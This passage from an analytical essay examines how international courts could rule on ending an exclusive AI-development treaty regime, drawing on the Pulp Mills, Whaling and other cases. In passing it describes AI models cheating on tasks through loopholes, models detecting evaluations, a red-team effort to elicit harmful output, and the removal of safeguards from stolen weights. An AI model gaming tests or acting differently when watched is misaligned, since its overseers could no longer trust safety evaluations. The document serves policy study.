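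A court could judge whether experts had reached a consensus if the treaty specified whom to ask and what majority was needed. If the condition were agreement by "three-quarters of the scientific panel", the court would only have to check the result of a vote. If it were "an established consensus", the phrase Scher and colleagues use, the judges would have to choose the experts and decide how many dissenters to ignore. There is no consensus at present. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI better than humans at all tasks would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

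The wording of the question also matters. Finke considers asking an expert council whether unrestricted development would make human extinction more likely over the next 25 years. But he points out that governments might weigh extinction against unemployment differently from the council, or tolerate more or less risk. Science cannot settle those disagreements. That is also the main problem with a condition that development be "safe enough". Experts might eventually estimate the risk, but somebody would still have to decide whether to accept it, and judges have no better claim to decide that than anyone else.

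### Why AI measurements are open to challenge

A measured threshold looks like the best compromise, since it concerns the technology and produces a number, but AI researchers have no widely agreed method for measuring what a model can do. In *Pulp Mills*, the Court did its best work when it could compare a measurement with an agreed limit. That case involved pollutants such as phosphorus, which chemists agree on how to measure in water.

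METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete in half its attempts, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The result can depend on how testers score attempts in which the model cheats by exploiting a loophole in the task. Scher and colleagues report that current models tend to exploit such loopholes despite their developers' best efforts. Suppose a treaty opened development to outsiders for models that score below 48 hours. A model that scored 12 hours with cheating counted as failure, and 70 hours with cheating counted as success, would qualify only under the first scoring method.

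Test software can have a similar effect. In another invented case, a model scores 60 per cent on a set of puzzles with the testers' standard software, and 95 per cent with software that its developer designed to help it keep track of earlier moves. The lower score would allow a fairer comparison with other models. But a regulator worried about what the model can do in practice would have good reason to use the higher score, since a developer would give the model the best tools available. A treaty that referred only to the model's score on the puzzles would not specify which one a court should use.

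The results of safety tests also depend on who takes part and for how long. Finke describes a 2025 test in which people tried to make an AI system produce harmful output in ten test cases. After about 3,000 hours of combined effort, nobody had succeeded in all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A certificate based on the first result would have been misleading about the system, even though it described the test accurately.

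An even simpler condition, the absence of AI-related incidents, has the same weakness. According to Finke, the AI Risk Repository counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. If a treaty left out deliberate misuse, the total would fall to 159. Finke also warns that someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause incidents on purpose.

An AI model may also detect that it is being tested, a problem with no parallel in the river and whaling cases. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could distinguish test transcripts from ordinary ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model could detect the test, although detecting it does not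 prove that the model behaves differently.

Drafters could prevent some of these disputes with a technical annex that named the test software, defined cheating and set the number of testers, but the annex would soon go out of date. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets the head of a technical body change limits on computation at once when waiting would be dangerous, though the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. A similar rule could keep the tests current. Judges would have to apply the scoring rules they were given, so whoever controlled the annex would have much of the power to decide when the monopoly ended.

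### One invented condition under four methods

To see how much the legal method matters, suppose a treaty contained the following condition:

*Exclusivity ends when tests under realistic conditions show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the consortium's systems escape human control in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks.*

The condition and all the facts that follow are invented. No court has judged anything similar, so the outcomes are inferences from cases on other subjects.

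The certifying body has run 40,000 tests without a failure. If a system fails in a share *p* of tasks, the chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*pn*), which drops to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3. Passing *n* tests in a row therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 40,000 tests this is 0.75 in 10,000, which meets the condition. The margin is thin, because a single failure would raise this bound to about 1.2 in 10,000, and requiring 99 per cent confidence would raise it to about 1.15 in 10,000 even without a failure.

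In 12,000 of the tests, the system wrote that it might be taking part in a test. Excluding these leaves 28,000 tests and raises the figure to 1.07 in 10,000, which does not meet the condition. The certifying body counted all 40,000 and certified that the condition had been met, explaining that the system had asked for human approval about equally often whether or not it had mentioned a test. State A, which is outside the consortium, wants to start developing AI. State B, a member, goes to court to keep the monopoly. Respectable scientists support each side.

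If the judges decided the question afresh and followed *Pulp Mills*, State A would probably bear the burden of proof, because it relies on the condition having been met. Since credible experts disagree about the 12,000 tests, the judges could find the fact unproven, and exclusivity would continue. State A might answer that State B should have to prove an official certificate wrong. If the judges accepted that, State B would fail to prove it because of the same disagreement, and exclusivity would end.

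**Reasonableness review.** A court following *Whaling* would ask whether the certifying body had adequately explained its decision. The body gave a coherent reason for counting the disputed tests, although a system could ask for approval equally often and still hide its worst behaviour whenever it suspected a test. The court would probably uphold the certificate, and exclusivity would end. If the body had given no reason, the court would probably reject the certificate on the same data. If the body had excluded the 12,000 tests and given an equally coherent reason, the court would probably uphold its refusal to certify, so this method in effect leaves the decision to the certifying body.

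**Court-appointed experts.** Neutral specialists could read the system's records and compare the two groups of tests in ways that the parties had not. If they reported that requests for approval are weak evidence about loss of control, so the 12,000 tests should not count, the judges would probably find the condition unmet and exclusivity would continue. But the judges would also learn from the report that only about 2,000 more tests without a failure would bring the total to 30,000 and meet the condition. If the experts could not tell whether the disputed tests should count, the judges would have to rely on the burden of proof again.

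A **binding neutral expert**, such as an engineer with powers like those in the Indus Waters Treaty, could reach the same view of the 12,000 tests. If the treaty allowed it, the engineer could then order the missing 2,000 tests and rule on the result. Exclusivity would end if the system passed them all and continue if it failed any. Only this method of the four would naturally produce new evidence before the decision. But the engineer would also have to say what "realistic conditions" means, which is partly a question of treaty interpretation. Lafitte's ruling on sediment at Baglihar caused years of argument for a similar reason.

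| Method | Likely outcome on these facts | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Exclusivity continues | Placing the burden on State B |
| Reasonableness review | Exclusivity ends | A certificate that did not explain why the disputed tests counted |
| Court-appointed experts | Exclusivity continues until there are about 2,000 more successful tests | Experts who thought the disputed tests should count |
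| Binding neutral expert | Depends on the extra tests | One failure |

The four methods give different answers even though everyone accepts the same test results. If negotiators spend years agreeing on the number in the condition but leave the method to the court, the court's choice of method can still determine whether the condition is met.

### For and against giving the decision to judges

Judges would have less to gain from the outcome than most other possible decision-makers. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the two leading AI powers set the policy and also settle disputes about it. Finke expects developers to work hard to satisfy an end condition, whatever its purpose, and other groups to try to keep the restrictions. Both would put pressure on a certifying body. ICJ judges have nine-year terms and no stake in an AI company's success. But a treaty could also make a technical body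 independent by giving its members long terms and secure funding, and they would understand the evidence better.

A court also has to explain its decisions publicly. The ICJ's Statute requires a judgment to state its reasons, so a losing state could at least see why it lost. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, would let their technical body hold closed sessions on a dispute. The Court's explanations on scientific questions have been uneven, however. In *Pulp Mills*, it dismissed the claim about the algal bloom in one sentence, and a losing state would learn little from a similar sentence about AI control.

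Finality may be the strongest argument for a court. Without an agreed judge, each state could decide for itself that the condition had been met and start training large models. A binding ruling would give all the parties to the case the same answer on the same day. But that answer could be wrong, or soon become wrong. A fixed date for reconsidering the ruling, like the one in *Kishenganga*, would reduce this problem if the monopoly continued, but would help less if the monopoly had ended and other developers had already built dangerous systems.

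The main objection is that the science is not settled. Scher and colleagues write that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. Courts can avoid some of these questions by reviewing another body's reasoning. But then they check only whether that body made its decision properly, and the public might wrongly take the judgment as proof that the technology is safe.

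Judges would also have to predict the risks of AI systems that do not yet exist. Ending exclusivity would allow new developers to build systems, perhaps with different methods, so even perfect tests of the consortium's current system would cover only part of the risk. Scher and colleagues say that no one can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained. A treaty could spare the court this task by having it decide only whether a particular system passed a particular test. The governments that chose the test would have to make the prediction instead, and they can answer to their own citizens for it.

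The last objection concerns the harm a mistaken ruling could do. Let *L* be the loss if a court ends the monopoly while wider development is still dangerous, and *D* the loss if it keeps the monopoly after the danger has passed. If *p* is the probability that wider development is still dangerous, ending the monopoly is the better choice only when *pL* is less than (1 − *p*)*D*, that is, when *p* is below *D*/(*L* + *D*). If the two losses are equal, the court needs to find only that wider development is more likely than not to be safe. If *L* is 99 times *D*, it should be more than 99 per cent sure.

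An ordinary standard of proof does not account for this difference. People who fear extinction would set *L* very high. Others would point out that a monopoly also has serious dangers. Forethought lists the concentration and abuse of power among the drawbacks of centralised development. Choosing the ratio is a political decision, and judges would make it by default if the treaty did not state how certain they had to be.

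Drafters could also limit the damage from any one mistake. Finke envisages raising the limit on computation gradually instead of ending the treaty all at once. A court could then rule on one modest increase, and several years of experience with it would provide evidence for the next. This works only if governments can reverse an increase that goes badly. Scher and colleagues argue that restrictions must come before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control its use as well. Each increase would therefore have to be small enough that a model trained under the new limit was unlikely to be too dangerous for anyone to run.

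## Jurisdiction, delay, secret evidence and compliance

A court cannot apply even a precisely worded end condition unless the states concerned have consented to a case. A ruling might also come too late, rest on incomplete evidence or fail to restrain the state that lost. The drafters of an AI treaty could reduce all of these problems, but some remedies need the agreement of the governments most likely to refuse.

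### What the United States and China have accepted

*Whaling* reached the ICJ because Australia and Japan had each declared in advance that they accepted its jurisdiction. Seventy-five states had such declarations in force by March 2026, according to the American Society of International Law's *International Law in Brief*. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are not among them. The United States accepted the Court's general jurisdiction in 1946 but withdrew that acceptance in 1985, after the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for armed rebels. The Reagan administration considered that dispute an "inherently political problem", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and the “World Court”*. The People's Republic of China told the UN in 1972 that it did not recognise the previous Chinese government's acceptance,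 and the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* lists no declaration by the People's Republic.

A general declaration accepting jurisdiction would be a weak basis for an AI case. Britain's excludes disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty also consent and take part. India's excludes disputes about measures to protect national security, and normally any dispute about a multilateral treaty unless all its members are parties to the case. Governments that saw frontier AI as a strategic technology could add similar exclusions.

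Governments could often exclude a dispute before anyone sued. Since August 2023 Canada has required six months' written notice of a case, one of several changes that *Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny, 2026) describes as an effective withdrawal. Britain also requires six months' notice, and may amend its declaration with immediate effect. A government given notice could therefore exclude the dispute before the six months ended.

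A dispute clause in the AI treaty would be more reliable, because a state could not withdraw from the clause without leaving the whole treaty. Most ICJ cases involving the United States have relied on such clauses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025). But China and the United States have both avoided them. When they joined the Genocide Convention in the 1980s, China rejected its ICJ clause and the United States insisted on consenting to each case separately. In October 2018 the United States announced its withdrawal from a friendship treaty with Iran and a protocol on diplomatic relations, after being sued under both.

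In 2006 China also opted out of compulsory procedures for several kinds of dispute under the law of the sea convention. *China rejects arbitration anew* reports that China cited this opt-out when it refused to take part in a case brought by the Philippines. In 2015 the head of the foreign ministry's treaty department praised the ICJ but insisted that all parties must agree on how to settle a dispute, according to *Chinese official on sea row* (2015).

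Drafters would therefore need to forbid reservations to the dispute clause and preserve the Court's jurisdiction over disputes that began before a member left. Neither power seems likely to sign a treaty with both rules. If one refused, the other states would have to choose between a treaty without a court and a treaty without a leading AI developer.

### A consortium that cannot be a party

The consortium could not be a party at the ICJ, so an opponent using a dispute clause would have to sue one or more member governments, and the judgment would not bind the others. The Court also declines to rule when the legal interests of an absent state are the very subject of the dispute, a principle it established in the *Monetary Gold* case in 1954. If a state sued one of nine consortium members, that member could argue that the case was really about the rights of the other eight.

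Other members of the treaty could intervene, as New Zealand did in *Whaling*, and the Court's interpretation of the treaty would then bind them too. Since intervention would be optional, the treaty could require every member to accept a ruling on an end condition, whether or not it took part in the case.

Another possibility is an advisory opinion that a treaty makes binding. The 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities provides for this in disputes between the UN and its member states, since the UN cannot be a party to a contentious case either. In the 1990s, Malaysian companies sued Param Cumaraswamy, a UN human rights investigator, over remarks in a magazine interview. The UN maintained that he had immunity, and its Economic and Social Council asked the ICJ for an opinion in August 1998. The Court agreed with the UN in April 1999. Malaysia had to accept the opinion as decisive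 because it had joined the convention.

An AI treaty could use the same method for disputes between the consortium and a state. The two routes compare as follows.

| | Dispute clause | Binding advisory opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start the proceedings? | Any state that accepted the clause | Only an authorised UN organ or agency |
| Can the consortium argue its position? | Not as a party | Yes, if it is an organisation of states and the Court invites its views |
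| What can the Court answer? | Disputes about the treaty, including their facts | A legal question, including facts needed to answer it |
| Who must accept the answer? | The states in the case | Everyone the treaty says must accept it |
| Can the Security Council enforce it under Article 94? | Yes | No, because its enforcement power covers only judgments |

The advisory route lets the consortium be heard but makes it harder for a dissatisfied state to start proceedings. The certifying body could ask for an opinion only with authorisation from the UN General Assembly, which the International Atomic Energy Agency already has. Even with authorisation, consortium members might vote to block a request. The treaty could prevent this by requiring the body to send a question to the Court whenever, say, five states asked it to, though the Court could still decline to answer. A dispute clause is therefore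 the safer choice for a state outside the consortium, if the other side cannot opt out of it.

Drafters could also avoid the International Court of Justice. According to the court's Handbook, the Permanent Court of Arbitration supports cases involving states, international organisations and private parties, so an arbitration clause could include the consortium. The law of the sea convention provides a closer model. A chamber of ITLOS, the convention's tribunal, can hear cases between states and the International Seabed Authority, which manages the seabed beyond national limits. The chamber can decide whether the Authority has broken the convention, but may not replace the Authority's discretion with its own. An AI chamber with similar powers could review a certifying body directly, so the dispute would not have to be treated as one between governments only.

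### How long a case takes

*Pulp Mills* and *Whaling* each took almost four years. Argentina filed *Pulp Mills* on 4 May 2006 and received a judgment on 20 April 2010. *Whaling* ran from 31 May 2010 to 31 March 2014, even though the International Court of Justice left out a second round of written arguments that Japan had requested. The first round in *Whaling* took 21 months, the hearings began more than 15 months later, and the judges then took over eight months to reach and write their decision.

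AI can change a great deal in that time. The research organisation Epoch AI compiled FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best AI model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026 another model scored 97.6 per cent, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the problems and cut their number from 50 to 43 in the meantime. Skill at mathematics also does not show whether a system is under control. But the change took about 14 months, which is less time than passed in *Whaling* before Japan filed its defence.

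A judgment after four years might therefore concern a system no longer in use. The delay would matter less for a condition about a date or a vote, but it could make a ruling on test results almost meaningless. The parties could keep submitting newer tests, but the other side would need time to reply to each set, which would prolong the case further.

The Court can act faster through provisional measures, which are orders to protect the parties' rights until it gives judgment. A state requesting an order must show, among other things, an urgent risk of irreparable harm to rights it plausibly has. In *Pulp Mills* the Court refused Argentina's request after ten weeks, partly because neither mill was due to start operating for at least another year. In *LaGrand*, a case about a German citizen on death row in Arizona, the Court ordered a stay of execution within about a day, but Arizona executed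 him anyway. In 2001 the Court held that such orders are binding.

Suppose a certifying body ended AI exclusivity and a member asked the Court to suspend the decision. The member could argue that a dangerous model, once trained, might do irreparable harm. But if the other side had only started building a data centre, the judges might find no urgency, as with the unfinished mills. By the time the data centre was ready, its owner would have spent a lot of money and would be harder to stop.

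The treaty should therefore set the rules for the interim period instead of leaving them to the judges. A certificate could take effect only after 60 days, and a case filed within that time could suspend it for up to a year. The drafters would also have to specify what happens if the year ends without a judgment. Otherwise, the state that benefits from the suspension would have a reason to slow the case down.

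Some courts work to fixed deadlines. When ITLOS receives a request to free a detained ship, its rules require a hearing within 15 days and a judgment within 14 days after the hearing ends. It decided its first such case, about the tanker *Saiga*, in three weeks in 1997. The judges had to decide only whether the detaining state should release the ship and crew in return for a financial guarantee. A ruling on an end condition would take longer, but six months might be feasible if the treaty named the experts and tests in advance.

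A treaty could impose that deadline on a new tribunal but not on the ICJ, which controls its own timetable. The parties could agree on short written arguments and ask for the Court's five-judge chamber of summary procedure, but the timing would still depend on the Court's other work. A deadline can also be too short. The experts in *Armed Activities* had about ten weeks, and the judges rejected much of what they produced.

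### Evidence that a state will not hand over

The Court cannot make a state produce a document. In *Corfu Channel*, it asked Britain for naval orders about its warships' passage through the channel. Britain refused, citing secrecy, and its witnesses would not discuss the orders. Article 49 of the ICJ's Statute requires the Court only to take formal note of a refusal, and the Court drew no conclusion against Britain.

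Yet the same judgment helped Britain overcome its lack of evidence. Because Albania controlled the coast, the Court allowed Britain to rely more freely on indirect proof that Albania had known about the mines. A state outside an AI consortium could ask for similar treatment, since the consortium would control the systems and most of the records.

The Court has remained cautious about secret documents. Völkerrechtsblog's *Fact-Finding or Just Evidence Assessment?* (2021), by the international lawyer Alina Miron, reports that the ICJ and ITLOS usually ask questions instead of issuing orders, and avoid treating a refusal as evidence against the state. When important evidence is missing, they prefer to decide the case on another basis. The European Court of Human Rights is stricter, and can treat an unjustified refusal as a breach of its convention and infer that the allegations are true. Miron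 doubts that this approach suits disputes between states, because it developed to help individuals who sue much more powerful governments.

In two arbitrations, *Guyana v. Suriname* and a dispute between Mauritius and Britain over the Chagos Archipelago, some documents raised security concerns. According to Miron, the tribunals had these documents inspected privately, either by the arbitrators or by an expert the tribunal had appointed, so that someone independent could check them without the government having to publish them.

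An AI model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, would need greater secrecy. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers could run the model and probably remove its safeguards. Giving the weights to an opposing government as evidence could therefore end the monopoly before the judges ruled on it.

The ICJ's ordinary procedure is badly suited to secret evidence. The court can hold hearings in private, but Article 43 of its Statute requires a copy of every document produced by one party to go to the other. A court-appointed expert could avoid this problem by examining the model at the consortium's site and reporting the results. The expert would learn very little about the model's behaviour from reading the weights alone, and so would need permission to run tests on the consortium's computers.

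Some test results would also be dangerous to disclose. A report might describe a way around the model's safeguards, or contain the model's instructions for making a weapon. The treaty could divide such evidence into three levels:

- overall results and methods, which the public could see
- detailed records, which security-cleared specialists for each party could inspect on site
- weights and the most dangerous outputs, which only court-appointed experts could examine

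Without the second level, a party could not challenge the expert's conclusions, just as it cannot challenge those of the ICJ's undisclosed experts. Cleared specialists could question the court's expert in a closed session, though their own government would have to accept that they could not tell it everything they learned. The third level would still be somewhat unfair, so it should be small, and at least two experts should examine the material independently.

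The treaty would also need a penalty for refusing access. If the consortium refused, suspending its training of new models until it let the experts in would be better than the usual assumption that missing evidence is unfavourable. A suspension would put pressure on the consortium without opening development to anyone else. The usual assumption could be dangerous, because if the consortium withheld results about an end condition, the court would assume that the condition had been met and end the monopoly. A refusal to share results does not make AI safe, and the consortium might have a genuine security reason for it. If a state seeking to end exclusivity withheld evidence, the court could safely apply the usual assumption, because the ban would stay in place.

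### Japan after the whaling judgment

Japan's response to *Whaling* shows how a state can obey a judgment and still regain much of its freedom to act. The Court's order covered only the JARPA II programme. Japan cancelled its Antarctic hunt for the 2014–15 season, but in November 2014 it proposed a new research programme, NEWREP-A, with a yearly target of 333 minke whales instead of about 850.

NEWREP-A was to last 12 seasons, with a review after six. Its operator, the Institute of Cetacean Research, says in *NEWREP-A (New Scientific Whale Research Program in the Antarctic Ocean)* that the program follows the Court's guidance. The design answered several of the judges' criticisms by including work on non-lethal methods, a more transparent calculation of the sample size, and a plan for what to do if the ships caught too few whales. But a review of the proposal concluded that it did not demonstrate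 the need to kill whales, according to Legal Planet's *Japan Removes Whaling from ICJ Jurisdiction*. Japan went ahead and caught 333 whales in each of four seasons, 1,332 in total.

Other states could not easily challenge the new programme, NEWREP-A, before the ICJ. In October 2015 the Government of Japan (2015) replaced its declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction with one that excluded disputes about research on, or management of, living resources of the sea. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan justified the exclusion by citing the law of the sea convention, which has its own dispute procedures. States might have used those procedures, but they could no longer rely on Japan's declaration to ask the ICJ to apply its *Whaling* judgment to NEWREP-A.

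In December 2018 Japan announced that it was leaving the whaling convention under Article 11, the treaty's withdrawal clause (*Statement from Japan Regarding Japan’s Withdrawal from IWC* (2020)). The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Agriculture, Fisheries and Forest* (2018) gave deadlock in the International Whaling Commission as the reason and did not mention the judgment. The ministry also announced that Japan would stop whaling in the Antarctic. The withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019, and Japan resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. Australia, which had won the case, said it was "extremely disappointed" by the withdrawal (Australian Government's *Japan to exit from International Whaling Commission and cease Southern Ocean whaling* (2018)).

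The judgment had some effect. Japan stopped the programme that the Court had ruled against, skipped a season and then killed fewer whales than it had planned to under JARPA II. But it resumed Antarctic whaling within two years and stopped only after leaving the treaty. It still hunts whales commercially in its own waters, and Japan Today's *Japan lands 1st catch of year as whaling season begins off Hokkaido* reports a 2026 quota of 145 minke whales.

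A government that lost an AI case could take the same steps. It could obtain a new certificate with better reasons, narrow its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, and eventually leave the treaty. The first step would be legitimate if the new reasons were sound. The treaty could make the others harder by requiring two years' notice of withdrawal and keeping the limits on AI training in force during that period. It could also give the court power to check whether a new certificate corrected the faults in the old one.

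### Enforcement and the veto

Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, UN members undertake to comply with ICJ judgments in cases to which they are parties. If one does not, the other party can turn to the Security Council, which may make recommendations or decide on measures but does not have to act. A decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it.

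Nicaragua tried this route after winning its case against the United States in 1986. The United States vetoed a resolution calling for full compliance with the judgment. In an AI dispute, both leading powers could use their vetoes to protect themselves or an ally.

Enforcement is weakest for a ruling that upholds exclusivity, because the losing state would have to refrain from training large models, and somebody would have to stop it if it refused. If the court ended exclusivity, the winning states could start developing AI without the Council's help, unless the consortium controlled something they needed, such as advanced chips.

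The treaty could provide its own penalties, such as a loss of voting rights or of access to chips and the consortium's systems. Similarly, a state that wins a WTO case can obtain permission to impose trade sanctions if the loser does not comply. The law of the sea convention makes decisions of its seabed chamber enforceable in each member's territory, like those of the country's highest court. A similar rule for AI would let national courts order a company to stop training a model. It would help much less against a government determined to break the ruling than against a company whose government respected it.

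### Could a mistaken ruling be reversed?

If a court ended exclusivity and the decision later proved wrong, the ICJ's narrow rule on revising judgments would probably not help. The treaty would need its own way to restore the restrictions when new evidence of danger appeared. If restoring them required a vote, states that had begun to profit from AI could block it.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran dealt with a similar problem by reversing the effect of the veto. If a participating state complained of serious non-performance, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Iran's allies could not use a veto to block their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, although Iran, Russia and China disputed their validity.

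An AI treaty could likewise restore exclusivity automatically after a serious warning, unless most members voted to keep development open. To discourage false alarms, it could require an independent technical body to confirm the warning first. The restored ban would stop new training only if governments obeyed it, and it would not remove models developers had already built.

The treaty could open development in stages, so that the decision stays reversible for longer. During a trial period of perhaps two years, new developers could train models only in monitored data centres and could not export or publish the weights. If a serious problem appeared, inspectors would know where the models were and could shut them down. Once a developer publishes the weights, people can copy them worldwide, and a court could not later recover every copy.
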